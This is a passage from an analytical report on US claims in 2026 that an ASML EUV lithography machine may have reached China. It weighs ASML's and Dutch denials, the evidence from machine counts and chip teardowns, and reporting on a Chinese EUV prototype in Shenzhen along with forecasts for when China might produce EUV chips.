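In April 2026, the month the MATCH Act reached Congress, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of the company's EUV machines might have entered China. The public learned of this in June. ASML and the Dutch government rejected the suggestion, and American officials refused to show any evidence.

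### From a private meeting to a public denial

Bloomberg's Hawkins and Leonard broke the story on 19 June in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*, relying on unnamed people who knew about the talks. According to these people, Lutnick brought up EUV at a meeting that also covered topics such as ASML's promises to invest in the United States, and more meetings followed. Lutnick and Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, both wrote positively about the overall conversation on LinkedIn without mentioning EUV. Some of the sources said ASML privately went into crisis mode. It wrote a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China" and began circulating it in Washington.

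By then, Fouquet had already publicly denied that an EUV machine had reached China, in TechCrunch's 5 May interview *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. Responding to reports that former ASML engineers in China had reverse-engineered the technology, he said that anyone who wanted to do that would first need a machine, and that there was none in China. The interviewer, Connie Loizos, did not yet know about Lutnick's concern, but Fouquet presumably did.

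Accounts of what Lutnick said differ. Bloomberg reported that a machine may have made its way into China, while Gore-Langton, summarising Bloomberg for DutchNews.nl, wrote that Washington believed one could be operating there. The difference matters because a machine could be in China but still in crates, and getting it to operate would take far more people and parts. Bloomberg's wording is safer to rely on because its reporters spoke to the sources. The headline of Shilov (2026), *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, could also mislead readers, since the only report was Bloomberg's and the US government had not published one.

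The Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions, including whether it had evidence of an EUV machine in China. ASML's shares, which had risen about 78% since the start of the year, fell by up to 2.7% that Friday. Investors evidently did not expect the allegation to do the company much harm, but their reaction is weak evidence of whether it was true.

### A whole machine, or parts and transport equipment

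Bloomberg's article reports two allegations from different groups of sources. People familiar with the meetings described Lutnick's concern about a whole machine. Several senior administration officials said they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China specialised equipment for transporting EUV machines and other components that could be used in them. These officials would not comment on Lutnick's meetings.

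The American officials claimed to have proof only of the shipments, the less dramatic allegation, and said it was too sensitive to disclose. They declined to say whether they had seen any evidence of a complete machine. Nobody outside the government has been able to examine the proof. Loizos (2026) wrote in *The US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* that the officials had apparently not shown it to ASML either. The Economist reported in July that ASML had asked for evidence several times and received none.

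Proof of the shipments would not prove that a machine had arrived. Transport equipment would be more suggestive than components, because a buyer has little use for a frame made to carry an EUV module without the module. But ASML legally ships many DUV machines to China, and those also need crates, lifting gear and protection from shocks. An analyst working from customs records could mistake DUV transport equipment for EUV transport equipment, or both kinds of machine could use the same equipment. A component that "could be used" in an EUV machine might also be an ordinary spare for a DUV machine, or go into a machine that Chinese engineers were building themselves.

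ASML's denial does not entirely rule out the officials' allegation. The company said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". That wording does not cover parts that EUV and DUV machines share, or transport frames, which are not used in a machine. Bloomberg presented the statement as a denial of everything the officials had alleged, and ASML probably meant it that way.

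The statement also covers only what ASML itself shipped. Fouquet went further in May when he said the idea that one of ASML's systems was in China was "simply wrong", which would also rule out a machine sent by a customer or dealer. The more cautious phrase "no indication" in the title of ASML's document describes what ASML has seen, and a company can't really vouch for more than that once it has sold a machine.

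The officials also argued that ASML was acting in bad faith, but much of their case concerned business that American rules allowed. They accused the company of putting short-term profit ahead of national security, and mentioned the DUV machines it had hurried to China, legally, before new Dutch controls took effect. They also said ASML was helping SwaySure, a partner of Huawei, to become more resilient to American rules, but gave no details. The United States put SwaySure on the Entity List in 2024, but American rules still let foreign companies do some kinds of business with it. Washington could order ASML to stop working with SwaySure, but President Trump's team had not done so.

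Hawkins and Leonard asked why the government had not taken tougher action if the officials had evidence of an EUV machine in China. The officials declined to comment. They might have wanted to protect a source, or to avoid a confrontation with China or the EU. They might also have lacked evidence strong enough to act on.

### What the Dutch government said

On the day the story appeared, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told reporters in The Hague that customs could investigate such cases and that prosecutors would step in if customs found criminal offences. He said the government had not started any action over the American allegations and called the Dutch system "incredibly robust". The foreign ministry told Reuters that equipment, components and technology need a licence if they "explicitly fall under" the control lists (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking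 tool to China*), which leaves out generic parts.

The following Tuesday, Sjoerdsma met Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington to discuss the MATCH Act (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). He said that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands had to happen "on a voluntary basis" (The Star, 2026, *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*). During the visit the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance of countries involved in supplying AI technology. The Economist reports that he tried to persuade Lutnick and others that the Dutch strictly enforce their controls, including those on EUV. In an interview on 2 July, he told the magazine that his government was not investigating the allegation, and he would not describe any conversation about it.

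On 23 June a member of parliament asked Sjoerdsma in writing whether the United States had given the Netherlands concrete information or evidence. He replied on 10 July that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they had none at present (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He would not say in public what information other countries had or had not shared, and he would not say whether the cabinet had known of the allegation before Bloomberg's article. He agreed that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

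How much the lack of an investigation weakens the allegation depends on what he refused to disclose. Dutch officials may have seen the American evidence and found no reason to act, which would be a good reason to doubt it. But if the Americans never shared it, the Dutch had little to investigate. His answer was also about enforcement, so it would not rule out quiet inquiries by an intelligence service.

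By the autumn the two governments were arguing mostly about the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma was talking about the bill when he told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and Quell's report of the debate does not mention the EUV allegation. As of early December, no American official appears to have published evidence for the allegation, and nobody appears to have withdrawn it.

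### Testing ASML's count

ASML says it has produced 340 EUV machines. According to its document, 314 are in operation, 26 have been decommissioned, and none is in China.

Neither category covers machines that are being assembled or shipped. Assembly takes about three months, so even at the 2022 output of 40 machines a year, about ten would be under assembly at any time, and others would be in transit. ASML may have counted these machines as operating, which would be a reasonable simplification in a document for politicians. But machines in crates are the easiest to divert, and the published count does not separate them from those that are printing chips.

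No government or auditor has published a check of the count, but some of ASML's figures could be compared with other records. The Dutch authorities license exports, and customs offices in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States should have records of the machines arriving. A machine that cost $150 million or more is also a major asset in the customer's accounts. If one disappeared from a working fab, the customer's managers, accountants and insurers would have reason to notice. For a machine to vanish without ASML finding out, the customer would probably have to help or be badly deceived.

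Inspectors would have to check nearly every machine to be confident that none was missing. If one machine out of 340 were missing and they checked 34 of the recorded locations at random, they would have a one in ten chance of discovering it, and checking half would raise that to one in two. A full count is feasible because most of the machines are in the fabs of a few large companies in friendly countries. Inspectors would need to match serial numbers on the main modules as well as on the frame, in case someone had swapped parts between machines.

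The 26 decommissioned machines deserve more attention than the other 314. Fouquet told TechCrunch that every machine ASML has shipped is either in use with a customer or has been "dismantled and came back to us". If so, ASML has, or once had, all 26. It has not said publicly which models they were, who owned them, when they came back or what happened to their parts. ASML could have stored them, reused some as spares and sent others for scrap. Each route would leave different records, and those of scrap dealers are the hardest to trace.

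The oldest machines are the most likely to be among the 26, and they would still be useful for study. Checking only 26 machines would also be quick. ASML could list the main modules of each machine and show where they had gone. This would address the American concern better than another assurance about the machines at TSMC, which nobody has suggested are missing.

Even a perfect record of the machines would not account for every part, because a machine would still count as one of the 314 if its old collector mirror or wafer stage had gone missing.

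### What monitoring and transport rules can detect

According to the document, ASML finds out automatically when one of its EUV machines stops, behaves oddly or goes offline. This would make it hard to take a machine out of production secretly. But a lost connection does not show whether the machine was moved or where it went, so ASML would still need someone at the fab to check.

Monitoring also works only while a machine is connected and switched on. A dismantled machine sends no data, so the system probably does nothing to protect the 26 decommissioned ones. It would also miss loose modules in a warehouse unless ASML had fitted them with separate trackers, which it has not said it does. For machines in transit, ASML has to rely on shipping documents and the people handling the crates.

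The document's third argument is that customers "cannot remove, transport and relocate EUV systems without ASML involvement", because the machines need specialised handling. This is a good argument that a customer could not secretly move a machine and use it again, since the work takes trained people and ASML's own tooling. But the handling ASML describes is a set of procedures, and someone willing to damage the machine could skip many of them, or even more if they wanted only a few modules.

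The officials' claim about transport equipment would matter most here, because if customers can't move a machine without ASML's special tooling, a set of that tooling in China would remove part of the barrier. ASML could test the claim by checking its own records to see whether all its EUV transport frames and lifting tools are where they should be. It presumably tracks this equipment, since it rents it out and gets it back, but it has published no count.

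"ASML involvement" could mean that one or more employees helped without permission and without management's knowledge. Fouquet said that ASML early on separated the staff who may see EUV technology, documents and training from those who may not, and that its team in China is in the second group. This safeguard makes it less likely that the team in China helped to install or run a machine, but it does not rule out help from people who learned about EUV in Veldhoven, Taiwan or South Korea and then left.

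ASML's defenders also point out that selling a machine to China illegally would have been foolish. Loizos notes that the company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from permitted sales there, which an illegal sale would put at risk. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argues that only a fool would endanger ASML's whole export business for one machine. This argument is persuasive about ASML's board, but it does not apply to a customer, supplier or employee who would not bear the loss. The industry experts who told The Economist that components might have reached China were thinking of suppliers and other third parties.

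### Multi-patterning and the chips China makes

If a Chinese fab were using an EUV machine for production, examining its chips might reveal it. Chinese chips have improved a great deal since 2019, and most of the progress in printing fine patterns comes from multi-patterning with DUV machines. The improvement can look suspicious to anyone who assumes that chips this fine need EUV. Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that the American concerns might reflect Chinese engineering progress rather than any failure by ASML to follow the rules.

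A single exposure with the best DUV machines can print lines about 36 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. In the simplest form of multi-patterning, a fab gets finer lines in three steps:

1. It prints every second line, makes the lines thinner than the gaps, and etches them into a hard layer under the photoresist.
2. It coats the wafer with photoresist again, prints the missing lines in the gaps, and etches those too.
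3. It uses the combined pattern in the hard layer as a stencil for the material below.

The finished lines and gaps are each about 18 nanometres wide, and the two exposures have to line up. If the second one lands 1.5 nanometres to one side, one gap shrinks to 16.5 nanometres and the next grows to 19.5. With an error of 2.4 nanometres, the gaps are 15.6 and 20.4. This is why the Dutch controls set their limits for DUV machines by this alignment error, called overlay, at 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres.

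Another method needs less alignment. The fab prints a ridge, coats its sides with a thin film and then removes the ridge, leaving two thin walls. Repeating this gives four walls and can in theory produce lines of about 9 nanometres, close to the 10 that a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. But the walls run in parallel, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into the shapes a circuit needs.

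Every extra exposure also adds another chance of a fault. If each exposure spoiled 1% of the chips, about 90% would still work after ten layers with one exposure each, but only 67% would work if each layer needed four. Real losses depend on the process, but they make multi-patterning more expensive even when it can produce equally fine lines.

Other companies used this technique for chips near the industry's cutting edge before SMIC and Huawei, which The Economist describes as its pioneers. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, a year before the first commercial product with EUV-made chips. A Chinese 7-nanometre chip is therefore no evidence of an EUV machine, because a fab with good DUV machines and enough time can make such a chip.

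### What a teardown can show

In a teardown, analysts cut through a chip and examine its layers under an electron microscope. They cannot see what kind of light printed a line, so they infer it. Multi-patterning tends to leave long parallel lines with cuts in them, and sometimes gaps that alternate between slightly wide and slightly narrow. EUV gives designers more freedom to use shapes that bend in both directions. Analysts also measure how densely the transistors are packed and compare the results with chips whose manufacturing process they know.

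TechInsights, a Canadian firm, has published the best-known teardowns of Chinese chips. In 2023 it took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. In December 2025 it reported that the processor in a newer Huawei phone came from an improved SMIC process, still clearly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights attributed the improvement to DUV multi-patterning and better chip design, and SMIC could have made both chips without EUV.

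This is fairly good evidence that Huawei was not making phone chips with EUV when SMIC produced those processors, because one machine in steady production could make a visible difference. At half a million wafer exposures a year and ten EUV layers per chip, it would contribute to 50,000 finished wafers a year. A wafer has room for about 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each, so even if half of them failed, the fab would get some 15 million good ones a year. Huawei would have a strong reason to put at least some of them in products that foreign analysts could buy.

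Teardowns reveal much less about a machine kept for research. A laboratory that prints a dozen test wafers a day, or has the machine in pieces, sells no chips for TechInsights to examine. Chips for the military or for government computers may never reach a foreign buyer either. Teardowns would also detect a production machine late. Even with ASML's help, Rapidus planned for about two years between its first exposure and mass production, so phone chips from 2025 could not reveal a machine secretly installed a year earlier.

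Finding EUV patterns in a Chinese product would also not prove that China had one of ASML's machines. Huawei might have obtained the chip from a foreign fab, or a Chinese-built EUV machine might have printed it. Analysts would have to establish where the chip came from before treating it as evidence.

### "Unverified" yet "not unfounded"

Some people briefed on Lutnick's allegation described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Both could be true if, for example, officials had an informant's report or an odd shipping record, which would give them some basis for concern without establishing that a machine had arrived. The Economist does not identify these people or say what they saw, and they may know only what the government chose to tell them. Their view is a reason not to dismiss the allegation, but it adds no evidence that an outsider can weigh.

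Gore-Langton reports that the United States had previously aired suspicions about EUV reaching China without producing evidence, which is a reason for caution. The House of Representatives' China committee, which has pressed for tougher controls, does not seem to have shared the concern in April. On 21 April its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote that stopping ASML's EUV shipments had secured the most important chokepoint in the technology competition with China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar urges US engagement with the Netherlands to close export control loopholes* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its investigation of equipment makers the previous year, also says that the Netherlands had denied EUV to the Chinese market. Moolenaar might not have known what Lutnick knew, and a ban can work in general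 even if one machine reaches China. Still, if he had heard of strong evidence, he would have had good reason to mention it in a letter about loopholes.

American officials also stood to gain from pressuring ASML. The administration had failed to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict maintenance in China. The American ambassador to the Netherlands, Joe Popolo, had linked the MATCH Act to trade negotiations, suggesting that a good deal with the EU would "take some pressure off" the bill. Some European officials and executives told The Economist they worried that Washington was trying to force ASML to move more of its business to the United States. The Commerce Department had also agreed to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American company developing a new light source for EUV machines. But xLight works with ASML and needs a machine to put its source in, so this interest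 is easy to exaggerate.

None of this shows that officials invented the allegation. The administration had taken no formal position on the MATCH Act by June, and evidence would have helped a campaign to pass the bill. A confirmed diversion would also have embarrassed the governments responsible for the controls, including the American one.

ASML and the Dutch government both had strong reasons to deny the allegation quickly. A breach could lead to ASML losing export licences and much of its credibility in Washington. It would also undermine the Dutch government's main defence against the bill at the time, which was that each country can be trusted to run its own export controls. Neither ASML nor the government has let outsiders check its records.

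A complete machine reaching China is the least likely explanation. A machine would have had to go missing without the customer or ASML noticing, or both would have had to accept a false record. Parts reaching China is much more plausible, because none of ASML's safeguards was designed to track every part. American officials could also plausibly have been mistaken, and the columnist quoted by Asia Times suggests that they confused DUV equipment or EUV parts with a complete EUV machine.

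The allegation may also have come from confusion with a Chinese prototype. Four months before Lutnick's April meeting with ASML, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had built a working EUV prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory. An informant who saw EUV light and parts from old ASML machines there could honestly have reported that China had an ASML machine.

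## The EUV prototype built in Shenzhen from parts and recruited engineers

American officials suspect that China has an ASML EUV machine, but much more is public about an EUV machine that engineers in China reportedly built themselves. On 17 December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

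### What the machine can do

The team finished the prototype in early 2025 and was still testing it at the end of the year. It fills almost an entire factory floor. The builders first tried to match the size of ASML's machines, failed, and then made theirs many times larger to get more power. The extra size is less of a problem in a laboratory than in a fab, where cleanroom space is expensive. However, parts are harder to keep aligned when they are further apart.

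The prototype's main weakness is its optics. The team has struggled to get mirrors as good as the ones ZEISS makes for ASML. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the machine operational by finding a way to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. In March 2025 the institute was offering "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers with doctorates, so it was evidently short of specialists.

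Reuters' sources said that the prototype produces light but has made no working chips, so "operational" could mean that it has only lit up its mirrors or that it has printed test lines, which would be much further along. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, an August 2026 overview from Tom's Hardware, says the machine has not exposed a wafer and attributes this to Reuters, but the Reuters article doesn't say that.

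The term "prototype" is just as vague. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. It also calls its 2006 and 2010 machines prototypes, and those came 13 and nine years before the first commercial chips. At ASML's pace, a machine properly called a prototype could be anywhere from nine to 18 years away from commercial production.

Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China will have made meaningful progress if the light source is powerful enough, reliable, and doesn't cause too much contamination. Nobody has published figures for any of these.

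### How many people stand behind each claim

| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers built the prototype | two people with knowledge of the project |
| It produces EUV light but has made no working chips | the same two people |
| Its optics are the main reason it lags behind ASML's machines | the same two people |
| Its parts include salvaged and second-hand ones | the same two people |
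| It contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon | one of the two, and another source |
| The Changchun institute got EUV light into the optics | one person |
| Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved | the two people and a third |
| Recruits received identity cards in false names | one person, confirmed by another |
| Some naturalised foreign citizens received Chinese passports | two further people |
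| Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan | Chinese policy documents |
| Old ASML equipment was on sale in China in October 2025 | online auction listings |

Most of the story therefore depends on two anonymous people. Both may be right, but they could have heard some of it from the same colleagues, and people on a secret project often know only their own part. The documents are easier to trust, but they show only that China was paying well for chip experts and that old ASML equipment was for sale there. They don't show that the prototype exists.

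Huawei and the Chinese authorities didn't reply to Reuters. Without denying Reuters' report, ASML said it made sense that companies would want to copy its technology but that doing so was "no small feat". In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement makes it very hard to doubt that a Chinese EUV programme exists, but it doesn't confirm the details of the machine in Shenzhen.

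### Where the parts came from

According to Reuters, the team gets parts mainly by salvaging them from older ASML machines and by buying parts made by ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes hide the final buyer's identity. The prototype's components from Nikon and Canon are subject to export restrictions. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. The Nikon and Canon parts probably came from the two companies' DUV machines or are of a kind that many machines use.

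The team can't order EUV components from ASML's core suppliers because ASML's contracts bar them from supplying anyone else, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ZEISS makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. A Chinese buyer therefore has to find parts that someone else has already acquired.

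Some of this trade is public. Reuters' sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. Reuters also found listings on Alibaba Auction, a Chinese website, showing that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. These listings are the only part of the supply account that an outsider could check. But Reuters doesn't say that they included any EUV equipment or that the Shenzhen team bought anything from them. Selling an old DUV machine that is already in China also involves no export.

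The "older ASML machines" could be DUV machines, hundreds of which ASML has legally sold to China. Their owners can take them apart without permission. Industry executives quoted in Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* say Chinese companies often buy foreign chip equipment to study how its parts fit together and never use it for production. A DUV machine could supply sensors, electronics and examples of precise mechanical design, but not EUV mirrors or a droplet generator, which it doesn't have.

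Reuters' sources said that a team of graduates was reverse-engineering components from both EUV and DUV machines. If so, at least a few EUV components have reached China. They could be worn parts that a fab replaced, rejects from a supplier, or pieces of one of the 26 machines that have gone out of use. Reuters doesn't say which. Its sources described purchases from third parties, not the shipments by ASML itself that American officials alleged in June 2026.

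TechSpot, a technology news site, mentions rumours that someone intercepted an EUV light source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in transit, and that a secret Chinese laboratory then reverse-engineered it. That would be a serious diversion, but Cymer and its customer would notice the loss straight away. The rumour deserves little weight because it comes with no date, route or named source.

The trouble with the optics also bears on the American allegation. A complete ASML machine contains a full set of ZEISS mirrors, so engineers who had one would hardly have been struggling to obtain optics like ZEISS's in December 2025. The Shenzhen team therefore probably had no complete EUV machine then, or at least none with usable mirrors. A machine could still have arrived later, before Lutnick raised the matter in April, or gone to a different team, since Huawei keeps its teams isolated from each other.

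A Financial Times investigation of September 2026 found a similar reliance on foreign parts in China's DUV programme. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that helped develop China's first advanced DUV machine, uses ZEISS projection lenses, although ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), the newspaper's sources thought the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. The lenses would not work in an EUV machine, which needs mirrors. But the investigation makes the account of the Shenzhen prototype more believable, because different journalists found another Chinese lithography project that depends on parts its supplier says it never sold to China.

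### The engineers and the graduates

China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. It offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000, along with home-purchase subsidies. Two Chinese nationals working for ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

The Shenzhen team includes Chinese-born engineers and scientists who had recently retired from ASML. They know its technology well and have less to lose professionally than mid-career staff. One veteran was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names. Reuters doesn't say how many former ASML employees work there, which matters a lot for judging what the team can do.

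The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, who now leads a group working on EUV light sources at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. The group filed eight patents in 18 months. Reuters calls Lin ASML's former head of light source technology, while Low and colleagues describe him as a former research scientist there. His role at ASML affects how much he would know about the rest of the machine. Reuters presents him as an example of the recruitment drive but doesn't say he worked in Shenzhen.

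ASML has few ways to stop any of this. European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce abroad, as ASML found even after winning a large American judgment over stolen trade secrets in 2019. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the former employees in the Chinese programme. One prominent China watcher, cited in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), blamed the Dutch authorities for a "massive security failure". That seems harsh, since they can do little to stop a retired engineer from moving abroad.

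Around 100 recent graduates support the veterans by taking components apart and putting them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully earns a bonus. The exercise teaches the graduates the order in which parts fit together, how tightly they have to fit and which ones break easily. The project could later use the films to train other people, which would make it less likely to lose the knowledge if someone leaves.

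An EUV machine has about 100,000 components, or 1,000 for each graduate. If each graduate worked through one a week, the team would need about 19 years to finish. The real job is smaller because many components are duplicates or standard parts that nobody needs to study, but learning to make a component takes longer than taking it apart. The team presumably concentrates on the few hundred parts that China can't easily buy or copy.

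Reassembly can also go wrong. TechSpot relays a thinly sourced story about Chinese engineers who took an ASML DUV machine apart, couldn't get it working again and had to call in Dutch engineers, who soon worked out what had happened. Whether or not the story is true, a group that had practised on single components would be less likely to have that trouble putting a machine back together.

### Whether only ASML's people can make the machines work

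The prototype weakens the argument that EUV machines are useless without ASML. Former ASML engineers built a machine and got it to produce EUV light, as far as anyone knows without the company's documentation service, spare parts or remote help. That is harder in many ways than installing a machine that ASML has already designed and tested.

However, the same evidence supports a narrower version of the argument. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. So the project seems to have needed people with ASML experience, but it didn't need ASML's cooperation. This matters for export controls because ASML can refuse to send its engineers to a covert fab but cannot stop retired ones from going.

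How far a group of veterans could get depends on which parts of the machine they worked on. Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source mostly don't know how the optics work at all. A project could recruit twenty light-source experts and still have nobody who understood the mirrors. That would fit Reuters' report that the Shenzhen prototype's light source works but its optics lag, although the lack of ZEISS mirrors explains the lag just as well.

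Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that integrating the parts is the central difficulty. Each part has to work despite the heat, vibration and contamination from the parts around it. ASML and its suppliers learned to manage this over decades of testing and failures. Much of what they learned is not written down, and no single person knows all of it. Gilli and colleagues conclude that access to a machine, its blueprints or individual engineers can speed up work on a component but can transfer only a fraction of what China would need to copy the whole machine.

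This is convincing for commercial production but less so for research, which can tolerate frequent stoppages. It also doesn't show how well the Shenzhen team could run a machine that ASML had built. ASML would already have solved most of the integration problems in a diverted machine, and the team would have to restore the machine's settings after the move rather than discover them.

Running an EUV machine takes different skills from designing one. ASML's support engineers train for close to a year before they may work on a machine alone, according to Gilli and colleagues. They describe an engineer who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose and realised it was about to burst, which would have stopped the machine at once. A retired optics researcher would probably not have noticed. For a diverted machine, a few former field service engineers might be more useful than a famous scientist,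 and recruiters could find them among the thousands of people who have maintained ASML's machines at fabs around the world.

Experience also goes out of date. An engineer who left ASML in 2020 knows the machines of 2020, which would be a problem with a current model. But the parts that reach second-hand markets are mostly old, so the veterans' knowledge may suit the parts they can get quite well.

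### What happened in 2026

No later report appears to describe the Shenzhen prototype printing a working chip. In July 2026, Potkin wrote in the Reuters article *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the prototype was still years from production. Most of the publicly reported progress was in light sources, and none of it is known to be connected to the Shenzhen machine.

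In October, a start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype source that delivers over 15 watts and expected to need another three to five years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The company was founded in 2024, grew out of Tsinghua University and says 90% of the components are Chinese. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, electrical discharge, the Tom's Hardware overview reports.

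If its speed relative to its power matched that of ASML's 250-watt machines, a machine with a 15-watt source could process seven or eight wafers an hour, and one with a 100-watt source could process 50. These estimates are generous because they assume the light is as usable as ASML's and the rest of the machine is as good. Either source is far weaker than ASML's current ones but would be powerful enough for research if it ran reliably.

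Lin Nan's group reports that its source turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at roughly 5.5%, so with an equally powerful laser, the group's source would produce about 60% as much light as one that met the requirement. Its actual output in watts depends on how powerful a laser the group can build and run continuously.

Korean experts were unimpressed by the announcements. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, who researches EUV at Hanyang University, said China might be trying to persuade the United States that its export restrictions are pointless. He recalled the excitement a few years earlier about a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knew, had never gone into mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to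 show results. These are good reasons to distrust public announcements, but they apply much less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the Chinese government tried to keep secret.

The DUV programme made more practical progress. Citing one source, Potkin reported on 28 July that China had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. The producer, Shanghai Aishengna, was founded in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan in capital from two state-owned shareholders and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

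Reports differ on the number of machines. Two days after Potkin's story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five, about as many as it had planned for the whole year. TrendForce reports that in September the Financial Times gave a target of 12 by the end of the year for Yuliangsheng. The higher figure might include prototypes or count the two companies' work differently. Either number is small for "mass production", and the Tom's Hardware overview says many critical components still come from Japan and late deliveries have limited output.

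These DUV machines matter for EUV because they give Chinese engineers practice at making a complete lithography machine work in a fab. Like an EUV machine, they need accurate stages, good alignment and reliable software. But if a Chinese company still uses ZEISS lenses in a DUV machine in 2026, a Chinese substitute for ZEISS's EUV mirrors is probably a long way off.

### 2028, 2030 or a decade

Reuters' two sources said that the Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Most of the industry experts consulted by The Economist thought 2028 was unrealistic and said China could need a decade to build a fully functional machine, though they said it was progressing faster than they had expected. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), the bank UBS thinks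 China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within ten years and is about where ASML was in 2004.

Low and colleagues explain their forecast in the most detail. They use ASML's history in two ways:

- The industry began commercial EUV development in 1997, and TSMC used the machines for 5-nanometre chips in 2020, a gap of 23 years. If China's effort began in 2015, it would reach the same point in 2038. If it really began in 2021, the date would be 2044.
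- The Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008, which were 12 to 14 years away from 5-nanometre production. Counting from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

The second method depends heavily on which of ASML's early machines the prototype is compared with. If it is closer to the 2001 machine, the same calculation gives 2044. But ASML spent time on xenon before it settled on tin, while Chinese engineers already know which approach works. They also have state funding that doesn't depend on early sales, knowledge gained through theft or recruitment, and AI systems that can help with the millions of lines of software. Low and colleagues discuss all of these as reasons why China might be faster, but treat the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast.

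Much of the disagreement disappears once the forecasts are sorted by what they predict:

| Who | When | What |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal | 2028 | working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project | 2030 | working chips from the prototype |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | by 2030 | machines not yet ready for commercial use |
| Experts consulted by The Economist | perhaps a decade | a fully functional machine |
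| UBS | probably not within a decade | Chinese EUV machines |
| Low and colleagues | 2037 to 2044 | large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips |

Even if a laboratory could make a few working chips in 2030, China could still be ten years from making them in volume. The main disagreement is over whether China will need as long as ASML did. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, is among those optimistic about China's chances. The headline of TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts “Chinese ASML” by 2030* (2026) dates his forecast to 2030, but the article says only "within a decade".

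Volume production would also require other equipment and materials besides the EUV machine. Gilli and colleagues note that Japanese companies supply most EUV photoresists, that Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment for coating and developing them, and that two or three companies make the blank plates for reticles. A laboratory needs only small amounts of these materials and might get them through the same intermediaries as its machine parts, but a fab would need a steady supply, which governments could notice and cut off much more easily.

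Second-hand parts create a similar limit. They were enough to build one prototype, and they might be enough for it to print a chip by 2030, two years after the government's target. But each additional machine would need another set of salvaged parts, and the supply of old EUV equipment is very small. Until Chinese companies can make the mirrors and other critical components themselves, the Shenzhen team might be unable to build a second machine even if the first one works.

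## Penalties and prosecutions over chip equipment and AI servers

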